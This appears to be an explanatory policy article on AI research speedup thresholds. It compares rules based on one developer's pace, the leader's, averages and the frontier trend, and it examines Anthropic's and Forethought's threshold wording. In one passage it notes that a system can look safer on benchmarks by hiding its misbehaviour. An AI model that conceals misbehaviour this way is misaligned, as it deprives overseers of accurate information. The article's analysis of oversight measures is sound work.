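# Should an AI research speedup threshold apply to one developer or to the whole frontier?

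## What is an AI research speedup, and what is a threshold on it for?

An AI research speedup is an increase in the pace of AI progress that comes from using AI systems to do AI research. It is usually given as a multiple, so at 2x, a year brings as much progress as two years did before. A speedup threshold is a multiple that a company or government sets in advance, with a required response if the speedup reaches it.

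Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has such a threshold in its safety policy. Interest in the idea extends well beyond Anthropic. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. "Frontier" here means the most capable models in existence, released or not, and the few developers that build them.

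### How AI takes part in building AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the record of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research into two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble data.

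Developers first adopted AI widely for engineering work. One company employee at the workshop said he used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade answers, which once took human judgement. They often use a new model for such work before they release it.

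It is less clear how much of the scientists' work AI can do, though it has made some progress there too. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

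Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry about automating AI research. As AI does more of the research, people understand and check less of it. And if progress speeds up, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Suppose a legislature needs two years to study a new technology and pass a law. If progress is twice as fast as before, the technology will advance as much in those two years as it once would have in four.

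Safety research might speed up as well. Chan and colleagues doubt that it would keep up, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can test one change after another against a benchmark score, but a system can look safer because it hides its misbehaviour. They also give reasons why safety research might keep up. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work and can be monitored more closely than people would tolerate, and automating routine tasks could free researchers to do more checking. The workshop participants disagreed on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off, which is a good reason to want measurements.

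### Three quantities called "speedup"

The trouble is that "speedup" can refer to any of three quantities, and they come out at quite different sizes.

Researcher uplift is how much more research work people do per hour with AI help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, offers a picture of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026): at 10x, it is as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passes outside. (Ten times the staff would achieve less, since large teams get in their own way.)

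The pace of algorithmic progress is how fast developers learn to do more with the same computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines this progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The word "algorithmic" is used loosely here, because Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most of the gain.

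The pace of overall progress is how fast the models themselves become more capable, through better algorithms or bigger training runs. A common measure is growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In a survey of forecasters, METR (2025) defined this growth between two models as how many times more compute the earlier model's training run would have needed, with its original algorithms, to match the later model. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

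Doubling the first quantity does not double the third. Part of the reason, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that researchers supply the ideas and compute runs the tests, and neither is much use without the other. A team that writes its experiments in half the time still has to wait for the same chips. AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected this bottleneck to persist even with abundant AI labour, though they thought AI could extract more insight from each experiment.

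Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rough formula that both Tadepalli and Kwa (2026) use:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles what every researcher gets done and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

The gain then shrinks again because training compute grows no faster than before. Suppose that in an ordinary year better algorithms multiply effective compute by 4 and larger training runs multiply it by another 4, for a total of 16. With the faster research, algorithms contribute a factor of about 7.6 and training runs still contribute 4, for a total of about 30. At the old pace that much progress would have taken 1.23 years, so a 2x researcher uplift yields a 1.23x speedup in overall progress.

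The same assumptions give these figures for other levels of uplift:

| Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.23x |
| 2.83x | 1.77x | 1.39x |
| 3.52x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 7.4x | 3x | 2x |

The second row is based on a real case. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, asked what this implied for researcher uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or 2.83x. The true figure could be lower, because AI may write more lines for the same function and people now produce code they would not have written by hand. Even with an uplift of 2.83x, overall progress would be roughly 1.4 times as fast.

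Kwa and Cotra also show how easily these quantities are confused, since the same "2x" can stand for a 3.5x or a 10x change in how fast people work. Kwa guessed that Anthropic would reach its own 2x mark at a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, applying the result of Greenblatt's formula directly to the threshold. Cotra adds the step from algorithms to overall capability, and estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast and researchers to work something like 4 to 9 times as fast. Sustaining that pace takes more, perhaps 10x by now, because each discovery leaves a harder one to make next.

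These conversions are rough. Greenblatt's exponents are estimates, and the even split between algorithms and training compute was chosen here for easy arithmetic. (If algorithms supplied two-thirds of ordinary progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast for a 2x overall speedup, rather than the 3 times shown in the table.) Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its own best guess was about 10x, with an 80% chance of something between 2x and 50x. The gain from an algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. The order of the columns holds despite this uncertainty, because as long as compute matters, the speedup in overall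 progress is smaller than the uplift.

### Baselines and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A speedup multiple also needs a baseline, the earlier pace it is measured against. METR's 2025 survey gives a fully specified example. For a 3x acceleration, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

A threshold that doesn't specify a fixed baseline may fail to take effect even as progress accelerates. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year for three years. Measured against a fixed baseline, the speedup is 2x, then 4x, then 8x. Measured against the previous year, it stays at 2x, so a rule set at 3x would never take effect. Real baselines can also be ambiguous, though less seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at the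 company at roughly twice its earlier pace. Cotra describes the earlier period as the preceding twelve months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives March 2024 to October 2025.

The size of the multiple also depends on whether it includes every cause of faster progress or only AI's contribution. Kwa works through a case in which a developer's compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52x. Research then moves 5.1 times as fast, but AI's share of the speedup is only 2x, so a 2x threshold that counts AI's share alone would just have been reached.

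Nobody can read effective compute off a dial, so in practice people look at test results. Single benchmarks are poor for this, because models soon get nearly everything right and the scores stop moving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round the problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale; Epoch AI currently uses 41. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assign each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the known scores using

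score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place a 2023 model and a 2025 model on one scale even if they never sat the same exam.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score means nothing alone. A speedup would appear as a change in slope. If the best models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, the rate of progress on this measure has doubled. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen in a fairly straight line, which makes a convenient baseline, and that their method could detect a rapid acceleration.

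ECI has the weaknesses of the tests it draws on. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and a single number doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, which can include unreleased models.

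### What a threshold does

When the measured speedup reaches a threshold, the developer takes on a duty. That duty may be as light as telling a regulator that the pace of research has changed, or as heavy as slowing down. In between, the developer might have to admit outside inspectors or put stronger safeguards in place before research continues.

IFP favours an "if-then" arrangement. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a threshold was crossed, they would give companies incentives to move staff and compute from that research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Part of the appeal is political, because much of the disagreement over slowing AI comes from different forecasts of how large the speedup will get. Someone who expects the speedup to fade gives up little by agreeing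 to act if it doesn't.

A model can cross a threshold without anything dangerous having happened, and an early warning should work this way. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's "early warning threshold". How much error is tolerable depends on what a developer must do once the threshold is crossed. A false alarm that triggers a report creates some paperwork, while one that halts research could delay new medicines. Missed alarms matter too. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside.

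A threshold can specify the quantity, the baseline and the duty but still leave open whose pace counts, which could be that of any one developer, the developer with the most capable model, or the frontier as a whole. The choice can determine whether anyone has crossed the threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's figure of roughly 2x for Anthropic falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other developers' models. On those numbers, a single developer would be at or near a 2x threshold, while the wider group would be some way short of it. The choice also affects who is responsible after a crossing. If one company's pace triggers the rule, that company is the obvious one to inspect or restrain. If a frontier-wide figure triggers it, the duty might fall on every developer, including some that have not sped up, or on none in particular.

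## How do the possible rules differ, and when do they disagree?

Comparing the rules takes a little notation. Let C_i be the score of developer i's best model on a capability index such as ECI. The developer's present pace, g_i, is the number of points that score gains per year, and b_i is the number it gained per year in the baseline period. Its speedup multiple is

s_i = g_i / b_i

T stands for the threshold, and a rule fires when the multiple it depends on reaches T.

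| Rule | Fires when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Any-developer | max(s_1, …, s_n) ≥ T | At least one covered developer has reached the multiple |
| Leading-developer | s_L ≥ T, where L has the highest C_i | The developer with the most capable model has reached it |
| Frontier-average, mean | Σ w_i s_i ≥ T, with weights w_i that add up to 1 | The developers' multiples average out at T or more |
| Frontier-average, median | median(s_1, …, s_n) ≥ T | The middle developer has reached it |
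| Frontier trend | slope of F ÷ baseline slope of F ≥ T, where F = max(C_1, …, C_n) | The best score that anyone has reached is rising T times as fast as before |

With the same developers, baselines and T, the any-developer rule fires whenever the leading-developer rule or an average does, because neither the leader's multiple nor an average can exceed the highest multiple in the group. It can also fire when they don't. The median is a stricter version of the same test. With five developers, a median rule requires three to cross T, while the any-developer rule requires only one. A rule that required two would fall between them.

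### Why the frontier trend is not an average

The frontier trend falls outside this ordering. F includes only the highest score at each date, so four of five developers could stop work for a year without changing F, as long as the fifth held the record and kept working.

Epoch AI draws its trend as a straight line through the models that set a new best score on release. Of the thirteen models that did so in the two years to September 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose from 134 in October 2024 to 158 in May 2026, but none of the models that produced that rise counted towards the line, because another developer's model was always ahead.

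There is more than one way to build such a series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries four:

- only the models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat until the next record
- the same daily series, but with sloping lines between records

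The sloping lines deal with distortion from changes in release schedules. If developers release small updates more often, a series with one point per release can seem to show faster progress even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Epoch AI's broad finding, that progress had accelerated, held under all four methods.

The exact multiple is more fragile. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for the single date at which the slope changed most clearly. It found April 2024, with 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after, a multiple of 1.85x. Its September 2026 analysis instead separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from the earlier kind. That gives 14 points a year against 6, or a little over 2x. A frontier-trend rule with T = 2 would fire on the later analysis and not on the earlier one. (Neither figure isolates the part of the acceleration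 that came from AI doing research.)

### Four invented cases

The cases in this table are invented and use T = 2. Every developer's baseline is 10 points a year, so a multiple of 1.5x means 15 points a year.

| Case | Highest multiple | Leader's multiple | Mean | Frontier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One developer at 4.0x, four at 1.2x | 4.0x | 4.0x or 1.2x | 1.76x | 4.0x or 1.2x |
| (b) Five developers at 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
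| (c) A follower at 2.1x, a leader at 1.5x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| (d) A follower at 140 points gaining 20 a year, a leader at 150 gaining 10 | 2.0x | 1.0x | 1.5x | 1.0x for the first year |

In case (a), one developer makes four years' progress in a year, but the average rule is not triggered because the mean speedup is (4.0 + 4 × 1.2) / 5 = 1.76x, below the 2x threshold. The fast developer would have to reach 5.2x to raise the mean to 2x on its own. The median is 1.2x and would stay there however fast that developer became. The results under the leading-developer rule and the frontier trend depend on whether the fast developer also has the best model.

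No rule fires in case (b), though the field as a whole is moving almost twice as fast as before. The any-developer rule does fire in case (a), where the mean speedup is lower. This happens because every rule uses the same value of T. A policy with a threshold of 2x for any single developer and, say, 1.5x for the average would fire in both cases.

In case (c), the any-developer rule fires but the leading-developer rule does not. How much this matters depends on how far the follower is behind. The follower gains 21 points a year and the leader gains 15, so a follower 3 points behind catches up in six months, while one 30 points behind takes five years. The leading-developer rule treats both situations the same until the follower overtakes the leader.

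The rule also requires someone to decide who is leading. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. If one of those companies were at 2.1x and the other at 1.5x, whether the rule was triggered would depend on which company was ahead, and the scores are too close to settle that. Unreleased models can change both the ranking and the multiple, and outsiders may not know they exist. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its speedup from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

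Case (d) shows how late the frontier trend can show a speedup. The follower has doubled its pace, so the any-developer rule triggers at once. But the leader holds the record, which keeps rising by 10 points a year. After a year both developers stand at 160, the follower takes the lead, and the record starts rising by 20 points a year. If the regulator measures progress over the previous twelve months, it will see a gain of 15 points, or 1.5x, six months after the follower takes the lead, and 2x only at the end of the second year.

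A variant of case (d) differs only in that the follower has always gained 20 points a year, having started late and from a low score. No developer's research has sped up, so the follower's and leader's multiples are both 1.0x and the any-developer rule never fires. But the record starts rising twice as fast once the follower takes the lead, so the frontier-trend rule fires. The trend can therefore fail to show a real speedup for a year or more, and it can also double when one steady developer passes another.

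### Who belongs in the average, and how much each counts

An average depends on which developers it includes. Dropping two of the slow developers from case (a) raises the mean to 2.13x, so the rule fires. Adding five more at 1.2x to the original group instead lowers the mean to 1.48x. A regulator that extends an average rule to more companies may therefore make it less likely to fire. Extending the any-developer rule can only add cases in which it fires.

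Equal weights give a distant fifth developer the same influence as the record holder. An alternative is to weight each developer by its computing power, on the grounds that a speedup matters more where more research is going on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the computing power of five American developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last two columns below show each developer's weight and the result for case (a) when that developer is the one at 4.0x.

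| Developer | Chips, in thousands (90% interval) | Weight | Mean if this developer is at 4.0x |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 28.4% | 1.997x |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 25.8% | 1.92x |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 19.4% | 1.74x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | 16.3% | 1.66x |
| SpaceXAI | 615 (551–700) | 10.0% | 1.48x |

The rule fires in none of the five versions, though it comes very close with OpenAI, which would need a weight of 28.6% for the rule to fire. If OpenAI's chip count were at the top of Epoch AI's range and the others stayed at their central estimates, the mean would be 2.13x. At the bottom of the range, it would be 1.82x. Uncertainty about chip counts can therefore change whether the rule fires, even if everyone agrees on the speedups.

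The counts also cover all of a company's computing power, not just the part used for research. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) combines research, training and running models for customers, and OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development and serving users. Weighting by the total therefore gives a company more influence for having a popular chatbot. The estimates also leave out the leading Chinese developers, which Epoch AI says is mainly because its research hasn't reached them yet. And a small company that found a way to automate research with few chips would hardly affect the average, though its speedup could be as large as anyone's. Giving equal weight to each developer on a short, published list is cruder but easier to defend, because nobody has to estimate a rival's chip supply.

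A rule based on average speedup could also either average the developers' multiples or take the multiple of their average pace. Suppose one developer has gone from 5 points a year to 20, a 4x speedup, and another from 15 to 18, a 1.2x speedup. The mean of the two multiples is 2.6x, while their average pace has gone from 10 points a year to 19, a 1.9x speedup. With T = 2, the first method puts them above the threshold and the second puts them below it, so a policy that specifies only "average speedup" leaves the outcome open.

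### The danger behind each rule

People who favour different rules are often worried about different things. The any-developer rule suits those who fear that one company will race ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* explains why a speedup from better software makes this more likely. When progress depends on buying more chips, developers have to raise money or wait for new hardware, and a rival can rule out a sudden leap by estimating how many chips they have. If software alone can produce very rapid progress, those delays disappear and estimating chips no longer rules out a leap. Companies that cannot tell how fast a rival is moving may take fewer precautions for fear of falling behind. Toner and colleagues likewise describe automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". An average is badly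 suited to detecting this danger, because slower companies can keep it low even when one company is racing ahead.

Forethought proposes a threshold of AI that could drive a 3x speedup. Of the four invented cases, only (a) has a developer past that threshold.

The leading-developer rule addresses a narrower worry, that the most capable systems will improve too fast for anyone to understand them. A dangerous new ability is most likely to appear first in the best model, before anyone has experience with it. A follower at 2.1x is reaching capability levels that the leader's models have already reached, so evaluators have had some chance to learn what models at those levels can do. This argument weakens as the follower catches up. It also offers little reassurance if the follower is careless, since a model can do harm without being the first of its kind.

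Another worry is that AI as a whole will outpace society. In its 2025 survey, METR asked forecasters whether progress at more than three times the earlier rate would have extreme effects, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Effects on that scale depend on what the available systems can do, and very little on which company built them. The frontier trend, which follows the best model, is therefore a better measure of this danger than an average. If the 4.0x developer in case (a) is also the leader, society has to cope with the best model's capabilities improving four times as fast as before, regardless of the average across developers.

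An average across companies shows how widespread a speedup is. The frontier trend would double if the leading company doubled its pace while the other four did not speed up, and it would also double if all five doubled their pace together. The average would differ between these two cases, which would matter to a government deciding whether to deal with one company or the whole industry.

### False alarms

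The multiples above are exact, but real estimates are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9x, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier trend is no more precise, at 1.85x with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

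Errors of this size are a particular problem for the any-developer rule, because every developer it covers is another chance for a measurement to come out too high. Suppose that none of five developers has reached 2x, and that each measurement has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it has. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five measurements are right is 0.95^5, or 77%. The chance of at least one false alarm is

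1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With ten developers it would be 40%.

A 5% error rate is plausible. If a measurement has the proportional error implied by METR's 95% interval, a developer whose true multiple is 1.54x will measure at 2x or more about 5% of the time. For a developer at 1.7x, the chance rises to about 15%, and with five such developers the any-developer rule would be triggered 57% of the time.

Errors in measuring different developers are unlikely to be independent, however, because the measurements tend to rely on the same benchmarks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. An index that gives heavy weight to the subjects that have improved most could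 overstate every developer's general progress at the same time.

Shared errors make the any-developer rule less prone to false alarms, because five measurements that all go wrong together are equivalent to one. The effect is different for a rule that requires two developers to cross the threshold. The figures below keep the 5% rate for each developer and assume the errors are normally distributed.

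| Errors across the five developers | Chance that at least one appears to cross | Chance that at least two appear to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 17% | 5.5% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

Requiring two developers to cross the threshold cuts false alarms from independent errors by a factor of ten, but it does not help with an error that all the measurements share. Averaging has the same limitation. With five developers, it shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) but does not reduce a bias in the benchmarks they share.

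The two-developer rule also lacks the main advantage of the any-developer rule. It would not be triggered in case (a), where one company is at 4.0x and the others are at 1.2x, however accurate the measurements were.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each developer. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each measurement from 5% to 1% brings the chance of at least one false alarm in five independent measurements back to about 5%. If measurement errors are like METR's and each developer's true multiple is 1.54x, this means raising the cut-off to a measured multiple of 2.23x. The rule would then miss more real crossings. A developer whose true multiple is exactly 2x would trigger it a quarter of the time, compared with half the time when the cut-off is 2x.

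Checking the same developer twice looks like a better trade-off. If the second measurement also had a 5% false-alarm rate but its errors were independent, perhaps because it used internal records of algorithmic progress instead of benchmark scores, both would give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. Across five developers, the chance of at least one such double false alarm would be about 1.2%. The two checks would still miss developers close to 2x fairly often, but both would detect a developer at 4.0x almost every time.

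## Whose progress do AI companies' own thresholds measure?

Developers do not use these labels in their safety policies. Whether a threshold measures the progress of one developer or the whole frontier usually depends on a word or two, such as "our" or "the world's", and sometimes the policy omits that word. Anthropic's threshold measured the whole frontier's progress in 2025 and now seems to measure only Anthropic's.

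### Anthropic's 2025 threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1 (2025). A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic defined this acceleration by the growth in effective training compute of "the world's most capable model". The threshold was a year, observed or projected, in which that growth matched two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average pace from three components:

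- 4.2x a year from growth in the compute used to train frontier models
- 2.8x a year from more efficient algorithms
- 3x a year from improvements made after the main training run, which was an informal estimate

Multiplied together, these come to about 35x a year. Two years at that pace is 35², or 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

Squaring the yearly figure also squares any error in it. If the informal estimate were 2x instead of 3x, the baseline would be about 24x and the threshold about 550x. If it were 4x, the baseline would be 47x and the threshold about 2,200x.

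This is a frontier-trend rule. It compares the best model, whoever built it, with a baseline from the whole industry. The definition did not require a particular cause, so a year of enormous chip purchases could have met it, as could a year of automated research.

Under this wording, Anthropic could have crossed its own threshold because of a rival's progress. Suppose the rival had the best model and doubled its pace while Anthropic's pace stayed the same. The best model's effective compute would have grown 1,225-fold in a year, which satisfies the definition, even though Claude had done none of the research. Anthropic would then have needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models. It also expected to need a written case for how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals.

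An acceleration at Anthropic might not have counted. Suppose Anthropic was 18 months behind the leader, measured at the 2018–2024 pace, and then doubled its pace while the leader kept growing at 35x a year. Anthropic would have caught up after another 18 months. By then its effective compute would have grown about 43,000-fold (35³), but the record would still have been rising at the old rate. A measurement covering the previous twelve months would have shown the full doubling only 30 months after Anthropic sped up. The definition allowed for projected growth, so Anthropic could have acted sooner, but only if it had forecast that it would take the lead.

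Something close to this happened. The wording stayed in force until February 2026, and no model that Anthropic released in that time set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, the threshold in Anthropic's policy tracked other companies' models.

One argument for this approach is that if the danger is AI in general moving faster than society can manage, the best model is the one to watch. But the main duty was to guard Anthropic's own models, and a threshold on those models would have suited that duty better. Anthropic could have argued that it had such a threshold, since the definition began with "the ability to cause" an acceleration, and whether a model has that ability doesn't depend on what rivals do. Under the policy, any unintended ambiguity would have been settled by the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy.

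### Forethought's threshold on a developer's own pace

A week before version 2.1 took effect, Forethought published a proposal by Tom Davidson that made the opposite choice, setting the threshold at AI that could triple "the lab's pace of software progress". "Software" covers algorithms, data, and better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. A developer that used to halve the training compute it needed every twelve months would cross the threshold once AI could help it do so every four months. Over a year, that is an eightfold reduction instead of a twofold one.

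Davidson picked 3x partly because he expected that speedup to require AI that could automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. He also thought much faster progress might follow soon after.

Developers would have to act before they got that far. Davidson's warning sign was a doubling in the pace of software progress, meaning three years' worth at the 2020–23 pace in 18 months or less, with AI as a plausible cause. He chose a long period so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to set off the warning. If AI was very probably the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months would be enough.

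A developer that saw the warning sign would pause unless it already had strong protections, including security against state hackers and outside approval for its most important decisions. Davidson worried that AI's contribution might jump from almost nothing to 3x before anyone could observe a doubling, so he proposed a second check on how many AI research tasks a model could complete by itself.

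A company 18 months behind the leader would cross this threshold on the same day as the leader if both had the same speedup. The baseline is harder to set for xAI, which started in 2023 and so has no pace of its own for 2020–23. It would have to use the field's pace instead. Its multiple would then compare it with other companies, and a high figure might only mean that it had always been faster than they were.

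### Anthropic's current wording

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed the text to make clear that it meant the pace of progress.

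The two readings differ greatly, although Anthropic called the update minor. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 1.23x, so a company that took the threshold to mean doubled productivity would have crossed it much earlier. The update still left open whose progress had to double.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Its AI research speedup threshold has two tests, and meeting either one is enough.

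Anthropic meets the staff test if its models could fully substitute for "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The test clearly refers to Anthropic's own staff, but it could miss a large speedup. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, explains that AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then be far faster than before, even though the models could not replace the whole staff.

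Questions about staff are also hard to answer well. For the February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether its model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. METR pointed out that this answer covers both a negligible chance and one just under 50%.

The pace test is the one that involves a speedup. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling has to hold against two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. If r is the present pace, r₀ the expected pace without AI and h the fastest earlier pace, the condition is

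r ≥ 2 × max(r₀, h)

These invented examples use points per year on a capability index:

| Situation | r | r₀ | h | Doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research and nothing else changes | 30 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 15 | 7 | 15 | No, only 1.0x the fastest earlier pace |
| AI and a larger chip supply both speed up research | 30 | 20 | 15 | No, only 1.5x the expected pace without AI |

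Anthropic changed the wording in July to settle cases like the one in the middle row, where progress is more than twice as fast as it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the work of making better AI. In the same note, it admitted that the threshold had been hard to make measurable.

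### From 9x to 81x

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If training compute triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years' growth has to happen in one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic progress has to account for the remaining 27x, which is three years' worth in a single year (3³ = 27). Anthropic's 2x threshold on overall progress and Forethought's 3x threshold on software progress are therefore equivalent in this example. With the components Anthropic used in 2025, combined progress from algorithms and post-training improvements would have to be about 2.7 times as fast.

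The 81x figure is an illustration and would make a poor target. Anthropic earlier estimated ordinary growth at 35x a year, and against that baseline, 81x a year is a speedup of only 1.24x.

The baseline has also become harder to beat. In 2025 Anthropic used an average over six years, and it now uses the fastest stretch lasting at least three model generations. Suppose six successive generations improved at 8, 10, 9, 14, 15 and 16 points a year. Their average is 12, which the older method would double to set a threshold of 24. The fastest run of three averages 15, which raises the threshold to 30. The three-generation minimum does prevent one unusually good model from setting the baseline.

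Someone also has to decide when AI's contribution became "significant", because progress after that point cannot count towards the baseline. Epoch AI's frontier trend rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year since. If the baseline ends before reasoning models, the doubling threshold is 12 points a year, which the frontier has already passed. If some of the later period counts as progress without significant AI help, the threshold could be as high as 28 points a year.

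It must also be plausible that AI automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. It is unclear how strong the evidence has to be, because Anthropic first refers to reasons that "likely" relate to automation and then sets the condition at "plausible". A company that thought there was a 30% chance that AI was responsible could conclude either that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

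### Whose "aggregate capabilities"?

The staff test refers to "our models" and Anthropic's own researchers, while the pace test refers only to "the pace of AI progress" and "AI aggregate capabilities". Someone who knew the 2025 version could reasonably assume that the pace test still referred to the whole frontier, especially since the threshold appears in a section of recommendations for the industry.

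Other parts of the policy suggest that Anthropic means its own pace. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and some of Anthropic's commitments depend on whether competitors also have such a model. This implies that one developer can cross the threshold when another has not. The alternative explanations for a doubling, such as a larger staff, are also changes inside a company.

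Comparing progress with what it would be without AI is even harder for the whole frontier. Anthropic can use its own records and experiments to estimate how fast its research would go without Claude, but it has no comparable way to estimate how fast OpenAI's research would go without OpenAI's models.

Anthropic has applied the test to itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and "our overall rate of progress". METR likewise assessed acceleration at Anthropic rather than across the industry.

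The pace test is therefore best read as a threshold on Anthropic's own pace, although Anthropic has not written that into the policy. The omission matters because, on the figures Lorica compared, Anthropic would be at or near the threshold under one reading and well short of it under the other.

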